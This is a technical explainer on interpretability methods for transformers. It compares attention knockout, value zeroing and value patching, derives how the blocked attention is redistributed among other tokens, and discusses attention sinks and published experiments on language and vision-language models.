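# Attention knockout and value zeroing: what happens to the blocked attention, and what each test shows

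## Attention weights, value vectors and two ways to cut a connection

Attention knockout and value zeroing test whether information passes from one part of a text to another inside a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. In both methods, a researcher cuts an internal connection while the model runs and checks whether the output changes, but the two methods make the cut in different places. Value patching, which is closely related to value zeroing, keeps the connection but replaces the content it normally carries.

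In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used knockout on two models. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple", and blocked the end of the sentence from drawing directly on the words that name the subject, here "Beats Music". Blocking this connection in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. The drop may well mean that information about the subject travels directly to the end of the sentence at those layers. But the block also made the end of the sentence draw more heavily on all the other words, which could have disturbed the answer too.

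### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 48 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information across tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector and overwrite nothing. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps,

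$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the attention result and $m$ the MLP result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP works on one token at a time, so information can move between tokens only through attention, and these tests therefore cut only attention connections. A single cut blocks only one route. If the connection from "Beats Music" to the end of the sentence is cut, information can still move from "Beats Music" to "owned" and then, at a later layer, from "owned" to the end of the sentence.

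### One attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the residual stream. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a mid-sized model, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in all.

Take one head in one layer, and one token $i$ whose vector the head is about to update. The head multiplies each token's current vector by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together give a raw score, the attention logit:

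$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then turns the logits into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights of a given query sum to one. In most language models the sum runs only over token $i$ itself and the tokens before it, because a mask hides later tokens. The head's output is the sum, over tokens, of weight times value:

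$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

A final learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps $o_i$ to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to token $i$'s vector in that stream.

In the formula for $o_i$, the weights determine how much the head uses each token, and the values determine what information it writes (*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, 2026). A token's contribution to the output is the product $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, so a researcher can remove it by making either factor zero. The two choices are not interchangeable, because every weight shares a denominator with all the others.

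### The three edits

Let $b$ be the blocked token, the one whose contribution to query $i$ the researcher wants to remove or replace.

Attention knockout acts before the softmax, on the logit:

$$s_{ib} \leftarrow -\infty.$$

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the weight $\alpha_{ib}$ becomes zero. Its term also drops out of the denominator, so the other weights grow to keep the total at one. This rescaling is called renormalization, and the growth of the other weights is called redistribution. In code, the edit adds an entry to the mask that already hides later tokens, often using the most negative representable number instead of minus infinity.

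Value zeroing leaves the logits and weights alone and acts on the value vector:

$$v_b \leftarrow 0.$$

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced value zeroing, argues that zeroing only a token's value vector keeps the token's place in the attention pattern but stops it from adding anything to the other tokens. Deleting the token from a layer's input would also change its query and key, which would shift the pattern under study.

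Value patching also keeps the weights, and replaces the value with another vector:

$$v_b \leftarrow v^{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad o_i \leftarrow o_i + \alpha_{ib}\,(v^{\text{new}} - v_b).$$

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the right-hand form, with new values from a second run of the model on a different image and question. Value zeroing is the special case where $v^{\text{new}}$ is zero. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies a model that controls a robot, takes the new value from another observation of the same task and rescales it to the original's length, so that only the direction changes.

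Suppose the text is "The cat sat", the query belongs to "sat", and the blocked token is "cat". If the logits are 0, 0.92 and 0.41, the weights are as follows.

| Attention weight from "sat" to | "The" | "cat" | "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attention knockout | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Value zeroing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value patching | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The knockout doubles the head's attention weights on "The" and "sat", although neither word has changed. Value zeroing leaves half of the attention on "cat", whose value vector is now all zeros.

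An edit that preserves the attention weights is guaranteed to do so only in the edited layer. All three edits change what the head adds to the residual stream. Later layers compute their queries and keys from that altered stream, so their attention weights can change with any of these edits.

Papers differ in how clearly they mention redistribution. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) blocks attention from a model's response to an empty reasoning section in its prompt, and states that the softmax renormalizes the remaining weights. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compresses a text into a learned vector at the start of the input, knocks that vector out at selected layers, and describes the edit as "leaving all other computation intact". That description is hard to accept as written, because the vector receives 20 to 60% of the attention in some intermediate layers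 and the knockout shifts all of it to other tokens.

A method's name can also mislead, so the formula or code is a safer guide to which test a paper ran. Geva and colleagues put minus infinity into the mask, which renormalizes the remaining weights, though they call this "zeroing-out" attention edges. Setting a weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) tests two ways of dropping tokens, one that keeps the original weights of the rest and one that rescales those weights to sum to one. The version without rescaling gives the same head output as value zeroing.

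### Attention sinks

How much attention a knockout redistributes depends on how much the blocked token had, and in many heads one token receives most of the attention. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many queries, usually with little dependence on what the text is about. In language models it is most often the first token, typically a marker for the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large open-weight model, went to that marker in a typical prompt. They trace the term "attention sink" to work on long-text processing by Xiao and colleagues, and note that earlier researchers had described the same pattern as "null attention".

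The usual explanation starts from the softmax, whose weights must sum to one. A head must therefore distribute a full unit of attention even when no token in the text is relevant to the query. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls this a forced choice. A head can still contribute almost nothing by placing nearly all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector. Barbero and colleagues show a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mainly to the first token, whose value vector is the smallest of those they plotted.

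*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Suppose a single-layer model solves this almost perfectly but leaves a noticeable share of attention on ordinary tokens at a position where the output should be zero. The values of those tokens must then be close to zero. But the model uses the same values to compute the average at the trigger, where they cannot be close to zero. So the weight on the first token must approach one at every position without a trigger. For models with several layers, the paper proves only that a sink must appear in at least one layer, at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink, using ReLU attention,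 whose weights need not sum to one.

Evidence from less artificial models also supports this. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. This change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

Some released models also relax the rule. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS adds a learned sink logit to each head's softmax. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model then discards that logit's share without rescaling the rest, so the real tokens' weights can sum to less than one. A knockout in such a model still increases the other tokens' weights, but part of the freed attention goes to the artificial sink. The extra logit may not eliminate ordinary sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of a similar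 design in which the first token remained a sink in several heads, and the developers left the feature out of their final model.

A large share of attention does not by itself show that a token's content is unimportant. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in image-processing transformers. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, which let a head do almost nothing. Others have value vectors of ordinary length and add much the same vector to every token that attends to them. The two kinds have similar attention patterns and can be distinguished only by their value vectors.

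### Two explanations for a changed answer

When a knockout changes a model's answer, there are at least two possible causes. The query has lost the blocked token's contribution, and it has also received larger contributions from every other token. In the Beats Music example, the answer could change because the prediction at the end of the sentence depended on the company's name, or because the larger contributions from "is", "owned" and the other visible tokens disrupted it. Both causes can operate at once. If losing the blocked token lowers the probability of an answer while the larger weights raise it, the result may barely change, and a connection that matters will appear unimportant.

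Value zeroing rules out the second cause within the edited layer, because no weight changes there. Its own drawback is that the head's output loses a contribution that nothing replaces. Zheng and colleagues use both zeroing and score masking, their term for knockout, to test whether the robot's success depends on reading the value at all. In a separate test, they replace the value with a mismatched one to see whether it does harm.

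The two causes are easiest to distinguish at sinks. If a query gives 80% of its attention to the first token and that token's value is close to zero, a knockout removes almost no content but makes every other weight five times as large. Fesser and colleagues tried both edits on sinks with near-zero values. Setting the value to zero had little effect on the model's final representations of the image, but removing the attention to the sink disrupted them.

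## Working out where the blocked attention goes

A few lines of algebra about a single head give us reason to expect the contrast that Fesser and colleagues found between the two edits at sinks. The same algebra gives the size of each edit's immediate effect from three quantities that a researcher can record during an unedited run of the model.

### The head's output after each edit

Take one head and one query. Let $a$ be the attention weight on the blocked token and $v$ the blocked token's value vector. The third quantity is the mean of the remaining values,

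$$m = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_{j \neq b} \alpha_j v_j.$$

The unblocked tokens' weights sum to $1-a$, so dividing by $1-a$ makes $m$ a proper weighted average. Splitting the head's sum into the blocked token and everything else gives

$$o = a v + (1-a)\,m.$$

Value zeroing removes the first term and leaves $(1-a)m$, so the output changes by $-av$.

For the knockout, the new weights come first. Each original weight is $e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. Removing the blocked token's term shrinks that sum from $Z$ to $(1-a)Z$, so every remaining weight becomes $\alpha_j/(1-a)$. The head then outputs exactly $m$, and the change is

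$$m - a v - (1-a)m = a(m - v).$$

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the same equivalence for any mask. Setting the masked logits to minus infinity before the softmax gives the same weights as computing the softmax first, deleting the masked entries and rescaling the rest. The last line of the derivation loosely writes the mask as a factor on the logits. Multiplying a logit by zero would make it zero rather than minus infinity, so the token would still receive attention.

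| Edit | Head output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $av + (1-a)m$ | $0$ |
| Value zeroing | $(1-a)m$ | $-av$ |
| Attention knockout | $m$ | $a(m-v)$ |
| Value patching | $av^{\text{new}} + (1-a)m$ | $a(v^{\text{new}}-v)$ |

The change from knockout differs from the change from zeroing by $am$, which is the whole effect of redistribution. Zheng and colleagues split the effect the same way, writing $B$ for the blocked token's contribution and $C$ for what renormalization adds. Zeroing then changes the output by $-B$, and masking changes it by $C-B$.

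Researchers often block several tokens at once, such as all the tokens of "Beats Music". The formulas still hold if $a$ is the total weight on those tokens and $v$ is the weighted average of their values. They also hold for GPT-OSS if the learned sink logit is treated as an extra unblocked token with a value of zero.

If a researcher edits several layers, the formulas are exact only for the first, since the later ones receive altered inputs.

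### Scaling in one head and in a whole layer

The knockout output $m$ is the zeroing output $(1-a)m$ divided by $1-a$. Within one head, the two outputs therefore point in the same direction, but the knockout output is longer by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. This factor is about 1.05 when the blocked token has 5% of the attention, 2 at 50%, 5 at 80% and 20 at 95%.

These factors matter most at sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as zero, so the head's ordinary output is $(1-a)m$. The paper describes $1-a$ as an implicit gate on the head. The gate depends on how far the sink's logit exceeds the other logits combined, and a large sink logit keeps it near zero. Knocking out the sink sets the gate to one, so a head that was adding 5% of $m$ to the residual stream now adds all of it. Zeroing the sink's value leaves the gate unchanged and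 removes a vector that was already close to zero. This difference would explain the contrast that Fesser and colleagues saw.

The knockout output $m$ has an upper limit even though the factor $1/(1-a)$ does not, because $m$ is an average of the remaining values and cannot be longer than the longest of them. Near $a = 1$, however, the calculation becomes unreliable because $m$ depends on a handful of tiny weights. When Zheng and colleagues calculated the effect of masking the start-of-text token in their robot policy, they left out every query that gave the token more than 0.9999 of its attention in any head. That kept 97.2% of queries overall, but only about half in the layer where attention to the token was strongest. Averages calculated this way leave out many of the cases in which a knockout redistributes the most attention.

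The scaling rule fails for a whole layer, because each head gives the blocked token a different weight. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads after projection:

$$\text{zeroing: } \sum_h (1-a_h)\,W_O^h m_h, \qquad \text{knockout: } \sum_h W_O^h m_h.$$

Suppose a layer has two heads whose projected means are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that they give the blocked token weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After zeroing, the layer adds $(0.2, 0.8)$ to the residual stream. After a knockout, it adds $(1, 1)$. The first head's output is 5 times larger after a knockout than after zeroing, but the second's is only 1.25 times larger. Rescaling the layer's attention output after zeroing therefore cannot recover the knockout result unless every head gives the token the same weight.

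Changes in different heads can also cancel. Zheng and colleagues point out that masking leaves the layer's output unchanged whenever $C$ equals $B$ after projection, even if the underlying value vectors differ.

### Knockout as a value patch

Setting $v^{\text{new}} = m$ in the formula for value patching gives $a(m-v)$, which is also the change that a knockout produces. Attention knockout therefore has the same effect as leaving every weight unchanged and replacing the blocked value with the mean of the remaining values.

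Within a single head, value zeroing and knockout differ only in what replaces the blocked token's contribution. Value zeroing patches in zero, while knockout puts in more of what the head already takes from the other tokens. Knockout therefore increases the influence of the rest of the prompt but adds no information from outside it.

An ordinary value patch changes one vector per head, and that vector is used for every later query that attends to the token. But the mean $m$ differs between queries because each has its own attention weights. Reproducing a knockout by patching therefore requires calculating a separate $m$ for each head and query, then adding $a(m-v)$ to that head's output at that query's position. The two calculations should agree up to rounding error in the first edited layer, so comparing them is a convenient way to check the code.

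Viewing knockout as a patch with $m$ also shows that it preserves anything all the value vectors have in common. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* proves this for its two ways of dropping tokens. If the remaining weights are rescaled, adding the same vector $b$ to every value leaves the error unchanged. Without rescaling, the error shifts by $b$ times the weight removed.

GPT-2 adds the same learned bias to every value vector in a head. Attention weights sum to one, so this bias normally reaches the head's output at full strength, whatever the head attends to. It still does after a knockout, but after zeroing only the fraction $1-a$ of it remains. Part of the measured effect of zeroing may therefore come from losing some of this bias, which doesn't depend on the blocked token's content.

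### Which edit changes the head more

The knockout makes the larger change when $a|m-v|$ exceeds $a|v|$. The weight $a$ cancels. Squaring both sides and removing $|v|^2$ leaves

$$v \cdot m < \tfrac{1}{2}|m|^2.$$

The blocked value is at distance $|v|$ from zero and $|m - v|$ from $m$, the mean of the other values. The knockout changes the head's output more than zeroing does if the blocked value is closer to zero than to $m$, and less if it is closer to $m$.

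A blocked value less than half as long as $m$ always meets the condition, whatever its direction, so sinks with tiny values usually meet it. A value of any length also meets it if it is perpendicular to $m$ or points away from it. Zeroing makes the larger change only when the blocked value's component in the direction of $m$ is more than half as long as $m$.

How much larger the knockout change is depends on the length of $m$. An average of vectors tends to be shorter than the vectors themselves. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 other tokens whose values are equally long and mutually perpendicular, their mean is only a tenth as long as each of them. If the blocked token's value has the same length and is perpendicular to the others, the knockout change is then 0.5% longer than the zeroing change. If the values share a large common component, averaging does not cancel it, so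 $m$ stays long and the two edits can differ a lot.

The inequality compares vectors before the output projection, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a comparison in the residual stream should use $W_O v$ and $W_O m$. It also covers only the immediate change. Later layers can amplify a small change, and a large change can have little effect on them. In the robot policy, the edit with the larger local change had the smaller effect on the final action.

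### A numerical example

Suppose a query gives 80% of its attention to the blocked token, 15% to a token with value $(1, 0)$ and 5% to a token with value $(0, 2)$. The mean of the remaining values is

$$m = 0.75\,(1, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 2) = (0.75,\ 0.5).$$

Zeroing leaves an output of $(0.15, 0.10)$ and knockout leaves $(0.75, 0.50)$, which is five times as long, whatever the blocked value is. The blocked value affects only the output before the edit, and therefore how much each edit changes the output.

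| Blocked value $v$ | Original output | Change from zeroing | Change from knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1, 0)$ | $(0.23, 0.10)$ | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| $(3, 0)$ | $(2.55, 0.10)$ | 2.40 | 1.84 |
| $(0.75, 0.5)$, equal to $m$ | $(0.75, 0.50)$ | 0.72 | 0 |

The blocked token in the first row resembles an attention sink. It contributes a vector of length 0.08, yet the knockout changes the output by about eight times that amount. If the model's answer changed after this knockout, a researcher would probably be wrong to conclude that the answer depended on the token's content.

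In the second row, most of the output comes from the blocked token, and both edits cause a large loss. Knockout changes the output less than value zeroing does because $m$ partly replaces the lost contribution. Knockout also moves the output by 0.4 along the second axis, and all of that movement comes from redistribution because the blocked token had contributed nothing along that axis.

The third row can mislead in the opposite direction. The blocked token supplies 80% of the head's output, but knocking it out has no effect, because the other tokens supply the same vector and their weights grow by exactly the amount that was blocked. The null result correctly shows that the head can do without the token, but it is misleading if the researcher wants to know whether the token contributes.

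*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* studies an extreme version of this case, a toy model in which every token has the same value and the same weight. Without rescaling, the number of tokens the model must keep grows in proportion to the length of the text, but with rescaling a single token is enough.

If the blocked value in this example has the form $(x, 0)$, the two changes have the same length, 0.43, when $x \approx 0.54$. They still point in different directions, so they could affect the model's answer differently.

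### How the other tokens share the freed attention

Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, $1/(1-a)$. Token $j$ therefore gains

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-a} - \alpha_j = \alpha_j\,\frac{a}{1-a},$$

an amount proportional to the attention it already had. The softmax does not send the freed attention to the next most relevant token or spread it evenly. Most of it goes to whichever token was already receiving the most, and in many heads that token is a sink.

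Suppose the blocked token has an attention weight of 0.2, a sink has 0.7, and all other tokens together have 0.1. After the knockout, the sink has 0.875 and the others have 0.125. The sink gains 0.175 of the 0.2 that was freed, and the tokens with ordinary content gain only 0.025.

If the sink's value is near zero, the knockout behaves much like zeroing, because most of the blocked attention goes to the sink. Let $r$ be the average value of the other tokens. Then $m$ is only $0.125r$, and the redistribution term $am$ is $0.025r$. Without a sink, the other tokens would hold the whole 0.8, $m$ would equal $r$, and the term would be $0.2r$, eight times as large. An unblocked sink therefore prevents most of the disturbance a knockout would otherwise cause, while blocking the sink itself causes the most. If the sink's value were of ordinary length, the knockout would add 0.175 of that value to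 the head's output, strengthening a real signal.

Some methods specify which tokens receive the freed attention. *See What You Are Told* (2025), which aims to improve how models use images, takes a chosen fraction of the attention on sink tokens and gives it to image tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to their importance. The weights still sum to one, but no sink receives any of the freed attention, so the image tokens gain far more than they would from a knockout of the same sinks. "Redistributing attention" can therefore mean quite different operations in different papers.

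### Measurements in vision-language models

Several groups have measured where freed attention goes in models that process images and text together. These models are convenient for this because they often have sinks among both the image tokens and the text tokens.

In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested one example in LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model of this type. They identified the image tokens that acted as sinks and removed them before the first layer. These tokens had received 0.053 of the attention. After the removal, the text sinks in the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start of the input) gained 0.051, or about 95% of that amount. The proportional rule would give that figure if the text sinks already received about 90% of the attention. However, this is a single example, and removing tokens from the input also changes everything the model computes before the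 layer where attention is measured.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, offer broader evidence from ten vision-language models. They define an image sink as an image token that receives at least 100 times its even share of the attention on the image and lies outside the object the question asks about. The keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. The researchers set each sink key's component along that direction to the median for the image, and leave queries and values alone. This lowers the token's logit to an ordinary level rather than to minus infinity, so the edit is a partial knockout.

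In the four models that had image sinks and full attention in every layer, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by between 0.10 and 0.21. The largest rise was in InternVL3.5-8B, from 0.44 to 0.65. Attention on the object in question did not change.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that image sinks borrow their attention from the text sink. The attention's return to the text sink is weak support for this by itself, since the softmax would send most of it to the remaining token with the largest weight anyway. Their experiments on keys are more persuasive. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97% of the attention on the image.

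The figures also do not fit the proportional rule exactly. The text sink's share in InternVL3.5-8B grew by about 48%, and if the rule applied to the averages, attention on the object would have grown by about as much. This may be because the rule holds for each head separately, while the published shares are averages over heads and layers. Heads that gave a lot of attention to image sinks may have given almost none to the object. The researchers also edited keys throughout the model, which can change the queries in later layers.

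The models' answers barely changed, and accuracy shifted by at most three percentage points in these four models. At the layers where the image sinks were strongest, they held 29 to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their values were small and pointed in the same direction as the text sink's value. In the value-patching formula, the edit replaced $v$ mostly with a similar vector, so $v^{\text{new}} - v$ was small. When the researchers instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times. Accuracy still did not change, although the model's output shifted more than it had under the key edit.

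Google's Gemma-4 models were an exception. In most of their layers, each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink is too far back for the question to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, and their value vectors are of ordinary length. Editing these tokens' keys hardly reduced the attention on them but did change the output, in one model by more than a hundred times as much as in the full-attention models. Predicting where freed attention will go in a layer therefore requires knowing which tokens the query can attend to there.

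The most direct test of proportional sharing is in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which derives the rule for a region that loses only part of its attention. If a region with total weight $a$ loses an amount $\Delta$, and no other logit changes, every other region gains its own weight times $\Delta/(1-a)$. A knockout removes all of the region's attention, so $\Delta = a$.

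They tested this on 1,000 images with Qwen3-VL-8B by altering pixels in the tenth of each image that received the most attention. Average attention per patch fell by half in that region. It rose by about 43% in the tenth with the next most attention and by about 27% in the remaining four-fifths of the image. The proportional rule, applied to the published averages, predicts a rise of about 32% in both. Of the unaltered patches, those that already had more attention therefore gained more than the rule predicts. Per patch, the second region gained 2.47 times as much attention as the remaining four-fifths, although it had started with only 1.57 times as much.

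Kwak and colleagues found that predicted and actual gains correlated across images within each of these two regions, at 0.36 for the second region and 0.70 for the rest. They also report a correlation of 0.41 for everything outside the altered region taken together, which is hard to reconcile with their method. They scale each attention map to sum to one before and after the alteration, so the area outside the altered region must gain exactly what that region loses, and the predicted and actual gains should match perfectly. The correlations for the two separate regions are therefore better evidence.

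Some mismatch is expected in this experiment for two reasons. The model's image encoder combines information across patches, so altering pixels in one part of an image can change the keys of patches elsewhere. The attention maps were also averaged over heads. Neither problem arises with a mask of minus infinity on a single head, where proportional sharing is exact.

### Dropping many tokens at once

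*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* applies the same algebra to larger groups. It keeps only the tokens with the most attention and drops all the others, at every head, layer and query. If the kept tokens hold a total weight $M$, with mean value $\mu_S$, and the dropped tokens have mean value $\mu_T$, the errors in the head's output are

$$e_{\text{del}} = (1-M)\,\mu_T, \qquad e_{\text{ren}} = (1-M)(\mu_T - \mu_S).$$

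The first applies when the kept weights are unchanged, and the second when they are rescaled to sum to one. With $a = 1-M$, $v = \mu_T$ and $m = \mu_S$, the first is the change from zeroing and the second is the change from knockout, both with the sign reversed because the paper subtracts the edited output from the original.

The paper then measures how many tokens each head must keep to limit the rise in the model's average prediction loss to 5%. Rescaling reduced the number from 226 to 7 in Gemma-7B, from 33 to 15 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 14 to 8 in Mistral-7B. The researchers could not confirm that both sets of runs used the same passages, but a difference in passages seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemma's.

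Gemma-7B may be unusual. The newer Gemma-2-9B needed only 12 tokens without any rescaling. Much of Gemma-7B's sensitivity also seems to lie in its first layer, where limiting attention to 128 tokens in that layer alone raised the loss by 71%. A head that spreads its attention thinly over hundreds of tokens with similar values would behave like this, because dropping most of them shrinks its output and rescaling restores it. Confirming this explanation would require measuring $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ inside the model, which the paper leaves to later work.

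In these experiments, rescaling mostly made the disturbance smaller, whereas at a sink with a tiny value it makes the disturbance larger. Both results fit the inequality, because the outcome depends on whether the dropped values are closer to zero or to the mean of the kept ones. The effect of rescaling can also vary within one model. When the researchers ranked Mistral-7B's tokens by the length of their contributions instead of by attention weight, and allowed the loss to rise by 10%, rescaling increased the number of tokens needed from 9 to 11.

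## Choosing the edit that fits the causal question

Rescaling the remaining weights reduces the disturbance in some heads and increases it in others, so neither edit is always less disruptive. The choice depends on the causal question. In the earlier example, "Beats Music is owned by", a head might attend from the end of the sentence to the company's name.

| Question about the head | Edit | What stays the same in the edited layer | Meaning of a null result |
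|---|---|---|---|
| What would it do if the name were unavailable? | Attention knockout | The other tokens' logits and values | The model can manage without this connection |
| What does the name's content add, given the attention pattern? | Value zeroing | All weights and the other tokens' values | The answer does not depend on this contribution |
| Does it matter that the name is Beats Music and not another company? | Value patching from another input | All weights and the other tokens' values | The answer does not depend on whatever distinguishes the two values |

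Zeroing and patching can give different answers for the same head. Suppose the name's value vector encodes both that the subject is a company and that Apple owns it. Zeroing removes both facts, while patching in the values from "YouTube Music is owned by" changes only the owner. If zeroing lowers the probability of "Apple" and the patch does not, the prediction probably depended at this point only on the subject being a company. If the patch lowers "Apple" and raises "Google", the value carried the owner's identity, which zeroing alone could not have shown.

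Two papers from 2023 introduced knockout and value zeroing in their present form. The two groups chose different edits largely because they wanted to answer different questions.

### Knockout as a test of where information travels

Geva and colleagues wanted to find out where information moves when a model retrieves a fact it has learned. They borrowed the knockout from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and observe what changes. Anything the prediction needs from the subject must pass through some attention connection, so blocking a critical one should damage the prediction. They contrasted this with causal tracing, an earlier method that locates where a model holds information by corrupting the input and then restoring parts of the original computation to see which ones bring the answer back.

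"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It used sentences from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, keeping the 1,209 that GPT-2 completed correctly and the 1,199 that GPT-J did. It blocked the final position from attending to the subject tokens, to the other tokens or to itself. Each block covered every head in a window of 9 consecutive layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer can still reach the final position through a neighboring layer.

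The drop of up to 60% from blocking the subject tokens came in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability of the predicted word by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the final position first takes in the relation and then uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject. The order was the same whether the sentence began with the subject or with the relation.

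Their appendix shows that part of these drops came from blocking the first position of the sentence, which lowered the probability substantially whichever token stood there. When they repeated the experiment with the first position unblocked, the largest drop for subject tokens was 40% instead of 60%. For the relation tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, it was under 5% instead of about 20%. The peaks remained at separate layers, so the main finding about order still holds.

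Geva and colleagues attribute the extra damage to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Redistribution is a plausible mechanism, since the first token is the usual attention sink. Another of their measurements supports this. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, the attention update at the final position, converted directly into a prediction, favored the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. The rate fell to 30.2% with the subject blocked, and to zero with every position except the first blocked. So the first position never supplied the answer on its own, even though blocking it damaged the answer. This does not prove that redistribution did the damage, because the first token could supply something else that later layers use. Zeroing its value while leaving the attention weights unchanged would help separate the two explanations.

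The evidence that the subject's content matters is stronger. When Geva and colleagues blocked all the subject tokens except the last one, GPT-2's prediction usually stayed intact. When they left a different subject token open and blocked the last one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%. Both blocks redistribute attention, so redistribution in general cannot explain the difference. It could still contribute if the last subject token had much more attention than the others.

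Knockout and value zeroing both remove the blocked token's contribution, but only knockout enlarges the rest of the head's output. Geva and colleagues' statement that value zeroing "effectively results in the same blocking effect" as knockout is therefore correct only for the blocked token's contribution.

### Value zeroing as a measure of what a layer mixes

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* aimed instead to score how much each token draws on every other token at each layer. Many earlier studies had used attention weights for this, although the weights often concentrate on uninformative tokens. The paper also rejected removing a token from the layer's input, because that would shift the attention pattern it set out to describe.

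"Zeroing a token" can mean replacing its whole input vector with zeros, which can have a quite different effect from zeroing only its value vector. In the cat example, if the head has no bias terms, zeroing the input vector for "cat" also makes its key zero, so its logit falls from 0.92 to 0. Because the logit is 0 rather than minus infinity, "cat" keeps 29% of the attention, down from 50%. "The" rises from 20% to 29% and "sat" from 30% to 43%. The edit removes the content of "cat" but redistributes only some of its attention. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proves the same property for an attention layer over human-readable concepts. Zeroing a concept removes its own contribution exactly, but the concept keeps a positive weight, and the other weights all change by a common factor.

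The researchers apply value zeroing in every head of one layer and recompute the layer's output for the token that attends to the blocked one. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original output vectors, which depends on the angle between them. They take the output after the MLP, so the score reflects the edit's full effect on the layer's output. Geva and colleagues measured the effect on the model's final answer, which this score does not measure.

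Testing the score required sentences in which one known word determines the answer. These came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model has to choose between "do" and "does", and the cue word "pictures" determines which is right. Five sets of such sentences gave 4,276 examples, half of them for testing. The main model was BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It chose correctly 96% of the time before extra training on the task and 99% afterward, so a good score should assign a lot of importance to the cue word.

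Value zeroing gave the cue word more importance than the other context-mixing scores did, across all layers. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read singular or plural from the missing word's vector at each layer. The classifiers tended to do better at layers where value zeroing gave the cue more importance, with a correlation of 0.65 before the extra training and 0.64 after. The correlations for raw attention were 0.10 and 0.08. A simpler score, which multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector, reached 0.52 and 0.56, so much of the improvement over raw attention comes from taking the values into account at all. With so few layers, the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 is not strong evidence that value zeroing is better than the simpler score.

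A third test compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each input word. The correlations for value zeroing were 0.26 and 0.31, which are low but higher than for any other method. They may be low partly because blanking a word changes queries, keys and attention weights throughout the model, the kind of disturbance value zeroing was designed to avoid. Even a perfect measure of what one layer mixes might therefore not correlate strongly with the effect of blanking.

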